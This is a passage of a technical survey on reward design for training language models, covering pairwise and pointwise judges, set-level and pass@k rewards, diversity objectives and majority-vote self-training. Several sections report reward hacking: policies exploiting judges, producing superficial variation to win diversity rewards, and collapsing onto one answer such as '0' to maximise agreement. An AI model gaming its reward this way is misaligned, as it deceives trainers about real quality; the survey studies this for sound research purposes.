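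The advantage is less clear with text. *J1* (2025) trained pairwise and pointwise judges on the same preference data and tested them on pairs in which one answer was objectively correct. A pairwise judge got credit only if it chose the correct answer in both presentation orders. A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so order can't bias it, but it got no credit for a tie.

| Judge | Right in both orders, or by score | Verdict flipped, or scores tied |
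|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 8 billion parameters | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Pointwise, 8 billion parameters | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| Pairwise, 70 billion parameters | 61.2% | 21.9% |
| Pointwise, 70 billion parameters | 65.0% | 13.7% |

The scoring rule accounts for nearly all of the pointwise judges' apparent advantage here. If a flip or a tie earns half credit, as a random guess would on average, both formats score between 58% and 59% at the smaller size and about 72% at the larger. The pairwise judges' weakness is that they give a confident verdict when they are effectively undecided.

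Two surveys, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), report that order bias matters most when two responses are close in quality. Training produces many such pairs, since all the responses come from one policy. Trainers can run each comparison in both orders and combine the results, which doubles the number of judge calls. They can also reward the judge for reaching the same verdict in both orders. In *J1*, this lowered the smaller judge's flip rate from 36.8% to 28.7%.

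Pairwise judges are also more sensitive to superficial features. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. Across four open models, the preference switched in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but only 9% of comparisons based on separate scores.

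In a second test, both answers followed all the formatting instructions the judge was told to assess, so a tie was the right verdict. Pairwise judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of cases, while judges that scored each answer separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93%. A judge that gives most answers the same score will ignore irrelevant style, but it may also miss real differences in quality.

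The main argument for pairwise rewards in training is that pointwise scores are too noisy to separate similar answers reliably. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, reports that as a policy improves, its answers become alike and their pointwise scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. When the same answers were scored repeatedly, the random variation was about as large as the differences between answers. GRPO then magnifies this noise by dividing by the spread of the group's scores.

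The method ranks each group of responses by a tournament instead of scoring each response separately. Comparing every pair of eight responses takes 28 comparisons. A knockout tournament, seeded by first comparing each response with a reference response, takes 14. The two approaches trained models with similar win rates on travel planning, 32.5% and 32.9%. In the main experiment, the tournament-trained model won 41.8% of comparisons with a fixed set of baseline answers, while a model trained by GRPO with pointwise scores won 16.4%. But the pairwise judge received the model's reasoning and tool use, while the pointwise judge received only the final answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of judging in pairs.

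In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports and varied only how verdicts became rewards, keeping the judge, the training data and the number of responses the same. The figures for time and judge calls cover the first pass through the data.

| Reward | Judge calls per question | Training time | Score after one pass | Score after two |
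|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 hours | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Win rate over every pair | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.3 | 47.8 |

Pairwise rewards gave better results early on, but after two passes the best pointwise method had caught up with the all-pairs method, at 50.7, while the best tournament design scored 55.1. Each result comes from a single training run, and the ten tournament designs ranged from 41.2 to 52.3 after the first pass, so the best result is probably partly due to luck. The same type of model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged both the training and the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

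The number of comparisons grows quickly with group size. *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes that a group of G responses requires G pointwise judgements or G(G − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. For a group of 64, that is 64 judgements or 2,016 comparisons, and 4,032 if each pair is judged in both orders. Tournaments require far fewer comparisons, but a response's reward then depends partly on which other responses it was compared with. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one.

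That study also found that policies learned to exploit the judge in both formats if it answered without reasoning first. Judges that reasoned first produced policies that a stronger judge also rated highly. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), however, found that relative rewards helped even when the judge stayed the same. It converted a pointwise judge's scores for generated images into win rates within each group. Training on the raw scores had pushed the images towards an unnaturally dark style, and training on the win rates greatly reduced this. A win rate does not increase when a response widens its margin over responses it already beats, which probably weakens the incentive to push one feature to an extreme.

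### Winning against bad answers

A win rate doesn't measure absolute quality. If all eight answers to a medical question contain a made-up dosage, one of them still wins, and training makes it more likely. When a policy's responses are compared with each other, the average win rate is also one half whether the policy is improving or deteriorating. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell from their reward curve when training had converged and had to rely on a separate test.

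Pointwise rewards are often partly relative too. A Bradley–Terry score includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If all eight responses to a prompt invent a dosage, the least bad one can therefore still get a positive advantage. But a pointwise judge with a fixed standard can give all eight zero, in which case they provide no learning signal for GRPO, whereas a ranking always produces a winner.

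Trainers can also compare each response with a fixed reference answer. The win rate then measures progress against a constant baseline, but it becomes an ordinary pointwise reward. In Munos and colleagues' experiment, training against a fixed opponent also produced the weakest of the trained policies. Another option is to combine the win rate with an absolute check. Yang and colleagues added a point for following the required format, and a check on factual claims could work the same way.

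Another approach trains the judge on pairs but has it score responses one at a time. *Think Before You Score* does this for image generation, partly to allow larger groups. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) built pairs from a pointwise judge's training examples. Adding them raised the judge's macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over classes, by 2.5 points to 90.4.

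Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analysed the case where trainers already have numerical scores and can fit either the scores or the differences between them. They found that for linear reward models, neither method is always better. Differences cancel anything that shifts all the scores for one prompt, such as a harsh rater, but they can also make the estimates noisier. A judge trained on differences still gives each response a separate score, so it cannot represent a preference cycle.

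## How can several answers to one prompt be rewarded as a set?

Training can score several answers to a prompt as a set and credit each answer with the average score of the sets that contain it. Rewarding a set for having at least one correct answer shifts effort towards hard prompts, whereas including diversity in the score changes which policy is best. Models trained in these ways generally solve more problems when they get many attempts, but often become less reliable on a single attempt.

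### From a set's score to credit for one response

Let f(x, y₁, …, yₙ) be the score of a set of n responses to the prompt x. Drawing many separate sets for each prompt would be expensive, since 70 sets of four require 280 responses. *Poly-EPO* instead builds overlapping sets from a small pool:

1. Sample N responses to the prompt independently, with N larger than n.
2. Form subsets of n responses. With N = 8 and n = 4 there are 70 of them. If scoring is expensive, use a random selection.
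3. Score each subset with f.
4. Subtract the mean score of all the subsets, which leaves each subset's advantage.
5. Credit each response with the average advantage of the subsets that contain it. This is its marginal set advantage.

The training algorithm then uses the marginal set advantage wherever GRPO would use its own advantage. As the pool grows, the value for a response y approaches

E[f(x, y, Y₂, …, Yₙ)] − E[f(x, Y₁, …, Yₙ)]

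where the capital letters stand for fresh samples from the policy. In other words, a response gets credit for how much better a set does, on average, when that response is in it.

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Any n responses picked from the pool without looking at them are n independent samples from the policy, so each subset gives an unbiased estimate. The average of these estimates, which statisticians call a U-statistic, is also unbiased. The estimates are correlated because the subsets share responses, so 70 subsets provide less information than 70 fresh sets would.

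The mean in step 4 includes the subsets that contain the response itself. As with GRPO's mean, this changes the size of the average update but not its direction. If the algorithm uses every subset, the average update is N/n − 1 times the true gradient. The factor is 1 when N = 8 and n = 4. It is 0 when N = n, because there is then only one subset and its score equals the mean, so the pool has to be larger than the set.

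### Success multiplied by diversity

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* proposed scoring a set by multiplying the average reward of its responses by their diversity. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, and a varied set with no correct answers scores 0 because its average reward is 0. In *Poly-EPO*, diversity is the number of distinct strategies in the set divided by the set's size, n. A language model reads all N responses at once and groups them by strategy, so scoring every subset then requires only counting.

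In an example with N = 4 and n = 2, responses A and B are correct and use strategy 1, C is correct and uses strategy 2, and D is wrong and uses strategy 3.

| Subset | Average reward | Diversity | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | ½ | ½ | −1/6 |
| A, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1/3 |
| A, D | ½ | 1 | ½ | −1/6 |
| B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1/3 |
| B, D | ½ | 1 | ½ | −1/6 |
| C, D | ½ | 1 | ½ | −1/6 |

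The mean score is 2/3. A is in three subsets, whose advantages of −1/6, +1/3 and −1/6 average 0. B also gets 0, C gets +1/6 and D gets −1/6. Training therefore favours C, the correct answer that adds a new strategy. GRPO would give A, B and C an advantage of +0.58 each, and D −1.73.

This result depends on C having a strategy of its own. If C also used strategy 1, every pair would score ½, because a pair of correct answers would lose half its score for repetition and a pair containing D would lose half for the error. All four advantages would be 0, so training would not favor the correct answers over the wrong one. The original paper sets diversity to 0 when all the responses are alike, which makes this case worse. Pairs of correct answers would then score 0 and pairs containing D would score ½, so D would get +1/4 and each correct answer −1/12.

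Larger sets can cause the same issue under the newer definition. Suppose a problem has one strategy that works and one that fails, and the policy uses the working one with probability p. In a set of four, diversity is ½ if both strategies appear and ¼ if only one does. The expected score is p/2 − p⁴/4, which peaks when p is about 0.79. Without a KL penalty, the highest-scoring policy is therefore wrong about a fifth of the time, compared with more than a third under the original definition.

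Both papers present credit for unusual wrong answers as an advantage. *Poly-EPO* gives the example of a model that tries dynamic programming, an efficient method for certain problems, and fails the first tests. The model should keep refining that approach rather than immediately return to slow exhaustive search. This is a good reason to reward failed attempts early in training. But the score gives equal credit to a promising failure and a plain mistake that happens to look different, and the incentive remains as the model becomes more accurate. This incentive is easiest to justify on problems with several working strategies.

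### What pass@k rewards

The simplest set score is 1 if any response is correct and 0 otherwise. Its expected value for k responses is pass@k. If each response is correct with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts (its pass@8). The extra attempts are useful when something can pick out a correct one, such as a program's tests or a proof checker.

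*ROAM-GRPO* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass@k, which is one minus the share of k-sample subsets that contain no correct answer. With eight samples, two of them correct, 15 of the 70 subsets of four contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@4 is 79%. Set reinforcement learning averages over subsets in the same way.

For a single prompt, pass@k rises whenever p, the probability that one answer is correct, rises. Its gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 8, this factor is about 7.5 when p is 1%, 3.8 when p is 10% and 0.06 when p is 50%. *RSPO* (2025) notes that training gives a prompt more weight than usual only while the factor exceeds 1, which for k = 8 means while p is below about 26%. Thrampoulidis and colleagues find that two practical pass@k algorithms, which differ in other respects, also give more weight to difficult examples.

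This reweighting doesn't change which policy is best for a single prompt. A policy that is always correct is still optimal, even if it always gives the same proof. A diversity objective does change the best policy. Suppose two strategies always work and the model uses the first with probability q. Pass@k is 1 for every q, but the polychromic score for pairs is ½ + q(1 − q), which is ½ if the model always uses one strategy and ¾ if it uses each half the time.

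In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, either with GRPO or by having it imitate its own shortest correct answers. Three measures of diversity separated the methods in all three runs, and the correct solutions from GRPO were 15% less varied in wording. Yet neither method scored consistently higher on pass@8 or pass@32. A rise in pass@k is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned new approaches.

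### How to share the credit

Scoring answers as a set can give a wrong answer a positive advantage because it appears beside a right one, a problem that *RSPO* calls hitchhiking. This can happen in the simple version described in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which splits the samples into separate groups of k, scores each group and gives every member the group's advantage. *RSPO*'s own estimator gives weight only to correct answers.

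Averaging over all the subsets also solves this problem for pass@k. Subsets that contain a given wrong answer succeed no more often than subsets in general, so that answer's marginal set advantage is never positive. In a large pool, a wrong answer's advantage is −p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ and a right answer's is (1 − p)ᵏ.

Another option is to credit each response with the set's score minus the score of the set without it. For pass@k, a right answer then gets (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ on average and a wrong one gets 0. Both papers on polychromic objectives define set reinforcement learning to exclude this leave-one-out method, because it gives each member of a set a different signal. But the average difference between a right and a wrong answer is also (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ when every response gets the set's full score. Like the choice of baseline in GRPO, the choice between the two methods affects how noisy training is but not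 its objective. This is true for any set score, because the score of the remaining responses doesn't depend on the one left out.

### When pass@k training lowers pass@1

Training on pass@k can reduce the accuracy of single answers because all prompts share one model. If each prompt had its own policy, the training would raise the chance of a correct answer on every prompt. Barakat and colleagues show that improving a shared model on hard prompts can make it worse on easier ones. Pass@k gives the hard prompts so much extra weight that the total update can then reduce average accuracy.

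They looked for this conflict in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 86 competition problems it rarely solved and 464 it nearly always solved. Updates for the hard problems tended to oppose the average update. The easy problems still dominated the total update when all problems had equal weight, but pass@k weights reversed its direction. Leaving out all problems of medium difficulty probably exaggerated the effect.

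The conflict was smaller when Barakat and colleagues ran full training on a random sample of problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on pass@8 five times. On average, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The directions of the two gradients also moved apart during training, as the theory predicts. These results compare the trained model with the starting model rather than with one trained on ordinary reward, so some of the drop in pass@1 might have happened under any further training.

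This tradeoff helps when a reliable checker will evaluate all eight attempts, but it leaves a user who sees only one answer worse off.

### Results for polychromic objectives

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* tested the idea mainly on small agents that had to follow written instructions, such as "go to the red ball", in grid worlds with locked rooms. It adapted PPO, making eight attempts from each chosen starting point and grouping them into sets of four. Two routes counted as different if they passed through different rooms.

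On the "go to" tasks, the polychromic agents succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 46% for ordinary PPO and 73% for REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. When the agents had to start from a different room, the success rates fell to 61% for the polychromic agents, 21% for PPO and 41% for REINFORCE. Before reinforcement learning, the agents succeeded 30% of the time in this test, so PPO had made them worse at handling the change. The polychromic agents' advantage was small on some other tasks, and REINFORCE with an exploration bonus slightly beat them on two of the five task families.

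In a separate task, a model had to list triangles in a network it had memorised. Polychromic training produced more distinct and more novel triangles than PPO, but slightly fewer of its answers were valid.

*Poly-EPO* extended the method to language models, training Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems with eight responses per problem. A model of the same size grouped the responses by strategy. On unseen competition problems, pass@k was up to 20% higher than with the comparison methods, and the advantage grew with k. With 32 or more attempts, the original model did better than the GRPO-trained model, which suggests that GRPO training had removed approaches that sometimes worked. With polychromic training, responses to the same problem also began to differ earlier in the text.

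The number of distinct strategies among correct answers also rose during training, but this is weaker evidence than the pass@k results, which depend only on whether the final answers are correct. The same grouping model supplied both the reward and the measurement, so the policy could have learned to produce differences that this particular model classifies as distinct strategies.

In another experiment, a smaller model had to find pairs of numbers that satisfy a polynomial equation, such as x = 1 and y = 11 for y = x² + 3x + 7. There are infinitely many solutions, and they can be told apart just by comparing the numbers. The model soon settled on a single solution when trained with GRPO, but found more than five times as many with the polychromic objective. A multiplication task gave a similar result.

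Giving each response its own diversity bonus was less effective. In this baseline, the same grouping model sorted the responses, and those in small groups earned extra reward. The bonus is also relational because it depends on the other samples, but it rewards a response only for its own rarity, not for its effect on the rest of the set. The model trained this way also fell behind the original model at large k. However, the comparison does not show that scoring whole sets caused the better results, because the methods also differ in whether they add diversity to the reward or multiply the reward by it.

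When the bonus is added to the reward, the result also depends on the bonus's weight. At a weight of 0.5, a wrong answer cannot get a positive advantage once the model is right more than half the time, however unusual the answer is. *Poly-EPO* describes this as a defect, though it would be a safeguard on a problem with only one working strategy.

### Rewarding sets that lead to a better answer

A set of attempts can be useful even if all of them are wrong. One attempt might set up the right equation and then make an arithmetic error, while another calculates carefully from the wrong equation. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) rewards a set according to whether the model can use it to produce a correct final answer, so the method needs no separate measure of diversity.

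The model first writes a pool of attempts at a problem. For each of several subsets of the pool, it then reads the problem and that subset's attempts and writes several final answers. The subset's score is the share of its final answers that are correct. Each original attempt gets its marginal set advantage, while each final answer gets an ordinary advantage relative to the others written from the same subset. This trains one model both to write useful attempts and to combine them.

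The unbiasedness proof described above assumes that the order of the responses in a subset doesn't matter. It can matter here, because language models are sensitive to the order of their input. Hamid and colleagues prove that sampling ordered subsets would remove the problem, but in practice they used unordered ones so that the model would see more varied combinations.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared it with one trained by GRPO on the same number of tokens per problem. The difference depended on how the model used its computing time at the test:

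| Use of the model | Result relative to GRPO |
|---|---|
| One attempt, with more room to reason | About the same |
| Many attempts, choosing the most common answer | About the same |
| Many attempts, with credit if any is correct | Up to 11 times more efficient scaling |
| Repeatedly combining attempts into new ones | Up to 13.5% higher performance |

The result in the last row partly reflects practice at combining attempts, which the GRPO model was never trained to do. The third row involves no combining, so it is better evidence that the attempts themselves had become more useful as a set. In the first row, single answers did not become less accurate, perhaps because the model also had to learn to write one good final answer.

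### One sample from each of several policies

All these methods draw every response from the same policy, which limits how varied a set can be. If a policy uses five different approaches equally often, five independent samples cover about 3.4 approaches on average, and they cover all five with probability 5!/5⁵, or 3.84%. No other split of probability among the five approaches gives a higher chance of covering them all.

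*Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) trains five policies together and samples one answer from each. For language models, each policy is a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model. The reward depends on whether any of the five answers is correct and includes no diversity bonus. If m of the five are correct, the algorithm picks one of those at random and gives it an advantage of 1 − m/5. The other answers get 0.

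With separate policies, the probability of at least one correct answer becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The set succeeds if any one of its five policies solves the problem. If one policy always solves it and the other four never do, the set always succeeds, although a policy picked at random succeeds only 20% of the time. If each of five answers came from a policy picked at random, at least one would be correct 67% of the time. The objective therefore doesn't penalise specialisation, even when it makes most of the individual answers wrong.

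| Task | Pass@1, one policy | Pass@1, five policies | Pass@5, one policy | Pass@5, five policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 93.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| Knights and knaves (logic) | 56.8% | 39.8% | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 40.9% | 34.6% | 74.2% | 80.3% |
| School mathematics | 52.1% | 56.6% | 85.5% | 90.4% |

The trade-off is clearest in the arithmetic task, which used tiny networks rather than adapters. At least one of the five networks almost always solves the problem, but only a third of their answers are correct. Single answers improved only in school mathematics, where training with one policy was unstable and collapsed in two of three runs. The table uses the one-policy results from before the collapse.

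Extra parameters don't explain the gain on Sudoku, since one adapter five times as large still scored 74.2%. Five separately trained policies with the same total computing budget also did worse than the jointly trained ones. But the gain depends on the training rule. When Mahajan and colleagues used a leave-one-out rule that follows the exact gradient of pass@5, which the rule above does not, five policies beat one by 2.5 points on Sudoku instead of 6.1.

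Multiple policies are also practical only where the user or a checker can review every answer. On Sudoku, even the best of the five adapters solved fewer than half the problems when it made all five attempts.

### Variety in open-ended writing

A request for a poem has no single correct answer. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats diversity as a rational response to not knowing what the user wants. Suppose half of all readers want a comic poem and half want a sad one. Two comic poems please no more readers than one does, while one poem of each kind gives every reader something to like. This helps only if each reader sees the whole set. If each reader gets only one poem, varying the kind is no better than always writing a comic one.

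Much of the work on writing gives each response its own reward instead of giving every response in a set the same score. One method that *Creative Priming* (2026) uses for comparison rewards a response by multiplying its quality by its diversity. An unusual but worthless response then gets no reward, whereas a polychromic objective could reward it for making the set more varied.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a stricter version of this idea. The model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different role instruction, such as "You are role 3". A reward model scores the quality of each answer. If the score passes a threshold for that prompt, the answer also earns a diversity reward equal to its distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five. Using the most similar answer prevents one unusual response from making a repetitive set look varied. Without a role instruction,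 the model behaves as it normally does, so a user who wants one good answer need not get an unusual one.

The title comes from a test that gave the model the prompt "Name a shade of blue" 100 times. The trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. The table shows three larger tests with the same model, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Diversity is the average distance in meaning between answers. The quality scales differ between tests.

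| Test | Reasoning | Diversity, before and after | Quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative prompts (NoveltyBench) | Off | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Creative prompts (NoveltyBench) | On | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Scientific hypotheses (HypoBench) | Off | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| Scientific hypotheses (HypoBench) | On | 0.16 → 0.88 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| Ideas for papers (PreScience) | Off | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
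| Ideas for papers (PreScience) | On | 0.14 → 0.19 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

Quality fell in five of the six comparisons. The loss was small for hypotheses, where diversity rose several-fold, but large for creative prompts with reasoning on. Diversity also rose greatly in a fourth test, on open-ended chat prompts, but its quality figure comes from standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rather than from the chat answers.

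Those benchmarks measure the model in its standard mode, without a role instruction. The average accuracy of its single answers rose from 62.9% to 73.2% with reasoning off and from 75.8% to 76.8% with reasoning on. But with reasoning on, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%.

The quality threshold matters because training on diversity alone produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. Adding a diversity score to the quality score also worked poorly, because a small weight on diversity had little effect and large ones reduced accuracy. Models also learned to make their answers differ in superficial ways, such as switching language or writing at greater length, which the method penalizes separately.

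Other recent methods show smaller gains in variety with less sign of harm to quality. *RISE-RL* (2026) made sets of six creative responses 5.8% more diverse than those of the original Qwen3-4B while improving all five of its quality measures. Ordinary training against a scoring rubric made coherence and style worse. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) combined pairwise judgements of quality with a diversity reward for role-play, and its responses fell into about 30% more clusters on average. Training therefore seems able to add some variety without making the writing worse, though the different measures make it hard to say how much.

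Distance in meaning is also an imperfect measure of useful variety. In one example from *Forty Shades of Blue*, the prompt asks for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model names *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model names six different books, as the reward required, but four of them are *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Most are weaker answers to the question, and the similar titles suggest that the model was not searching very widely.

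## Can agreement among a model's own answers stand in for a correct label?

Agreement can often stand in for a correct label for a while. Training a model towards its own most common answers has raised mathematics scores nearly as much as training on correct answers. But the reward measures only agreement, and after long training on many problems, most models start giving the same answer to every problem. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently.

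### Voting among samples

In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and software returns the most common final answer. Sampling 40 answers per question improved arithmetic accuracy for all four models studied in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022).

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is independently right with probability p. A majority of five is right when at least three samples are, which has probability

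10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 60%, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If p is 40%, it is right about 32% of the time. With 65 samples, these figures are roughly 95% and 5%, so voting amplifies the model's existing tendency to be right or wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula, which shows that if p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as samples are added.

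Voting can work with a less accurate model when a question has many possible answers, because the right answer only has to be more common than each wrong one. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 7% of the samples, and a large vote nearly always returns the right one. If a single wrong answer gets 40% of the samples, a large vote nearly always returns that answer instead.

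*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. A vote over few samples can miss the answer the model gives most often, and drawing more samples fixes that. The model's most common answer can also be wrong, and in general nobody can detect this without outside information.

### Turning the vote into a reward

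Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning in *TTRL*. The model trains on the questions of a test without seeing the answers:

1. Sample 64 responses to a question and extract their final answers.
2. Treat the most common answer as correct.
3. Keep 32 of the responses, and give a reward of 1 to those with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model with GRPO, then repeat with fresh samples.

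In ordinary GRPO the other responses only set the baseline. Here they also decide which answer earns the reward, so the objective is relational. Ding (2026) works out the simplest case in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. With two possible answers and three votes, the average update to the log-odds of an answer with probability p is proportional to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. It is proportional to the gradient of p² + (1 − p)², the probability that two samples agree. Training therefore increases agreement regardless of which answer is correct.

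Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each test. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training. The first three tests cover mathematics, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
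| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as it did when trained on the correct answers to the same questions. Training on one test also improved its scores on the others.

Some of these gains probably have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, which suggests that something other than difficulty was limiting its performance. Training cut its average response to the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens (word fragments) to 624, so it may partly have learned to finish its answers properly. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) also caution in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated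 to correctness.

In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter model wrote its own practice questions and trained on its majority answers. Its accuracy in three-digit multiplication rose from 79% to 95%, compared with 83% for a control that rewarded only the correct format. On linear equations, its accuracy rose from 44% to 60%, but the control reached 55%.

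### Turning the vote into preference pairs

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses votes among a model's own answers to make training data for a variant of DPO. The model writes eight responses to each mathematics problem. A response with the most common answer becomes the preferred one, and a response with the least common answer becomes the rejected one. The method discards problems where the top answer gets less than half the votes, and weights each remaining pair by its margin, so a five-to-one result among eight votes counts for (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. The trained model then generates data for a second round in the same way, with a higher threshold for keeping problems.

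The starting model, Llama-3 8B, solved 41.2% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test. The table shows its accuracy after two rounds of training with different signals.

| Source of the training signal | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| An existing reward model | 50.1% |
| Imitating majority answers | 56.7% |
| Preferring majority answers to rare ones | 63.9% |
| Preferring correct answers to wrong ones | 64.3% |
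| Correct answers where available, votes elsewhere | 66.6% |

On the harder MATH test, accuracy rose by 5.3 points to 19.7%, and on a set of logic puzzles it rose by 6.5 points. Voting worked so well here partly because problems were discarded when no answer got half the model's votes. On those problems, the model was probably guessing.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that, if the winning answer to a question never changes, repeated training concentrates all the probability on it. Under a KL penalty of strength β, fully optimising one round's reward multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a winning answer that starts at 60%, whether right or wrong, rises to 80% after one round and 92% after two.

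This makes it puzzling that models can become more accurate than their own initial majority votes. After training on the AMC problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single answers were more than 20 points more accurate than its majority vote over 16 answers had been before training.

Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 15, and ten samples contain three 12s, one 15 and six other numbers that are all different. The vote picks 12 as the label, but the six other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0. On AIME 2024, the vote was initially right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This explanation is incomplete because 12 is the only answer rewarded in the example, so the update for that problem still pushes the model toward 12.

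Wilson and colleagues offer a better explanation. Each training update combines hundreds of problems to change the same parameters, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Correct labels on different problems tend to move the parameters in a common direction, while wrong labels move them in unrelated directions and cancel out. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the usable problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

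They also corrupted correct labels in two ways and measured how similar the direction of the expected update was to the direction with correct labels, where 1 means identical. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the similarity stayed at about 1. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29, and at about 30% the update pointed slightly the wrong way. The damage thus depends less on how many votes are wrong than on whether they are wrong in the same way, as they would be with a widely shared misconception.

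Training on correct labels still worked better than training on majority votes. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of the model's 64-sample majority on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct labels. The accuracy of single answers rose by similar amounts under the two methods, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct labels. Training on votes had mostly taught the model to give on the first attempt the answer it would previously have reached by majority.

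He and colleagues trained a small model on 32 problems for which nearly every majority answer was wrong, and its scores on other mathematics tests still improved. At least some of the early gain therefore doesn't require correct labels on the training problems.

### Collapse onto a shared answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer and tested it on competition problems it had not seen. With two training sets, its peak accuracy matched that of a model trained on correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward for agreement among the model's answers rose sharply. By then, the model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

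If a model always answers "0", its answers agree perfectly, so it earns the highest possible reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) includes a response with correct reasoning but "0" as its final answer.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Training was stable on sets of up to 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Even after they tuned the settings for stability, training on the full dataset still collapsed at around 1,000 steps. The stability of small sets helps explain why test-time training, which usually uses them, has looked safer.

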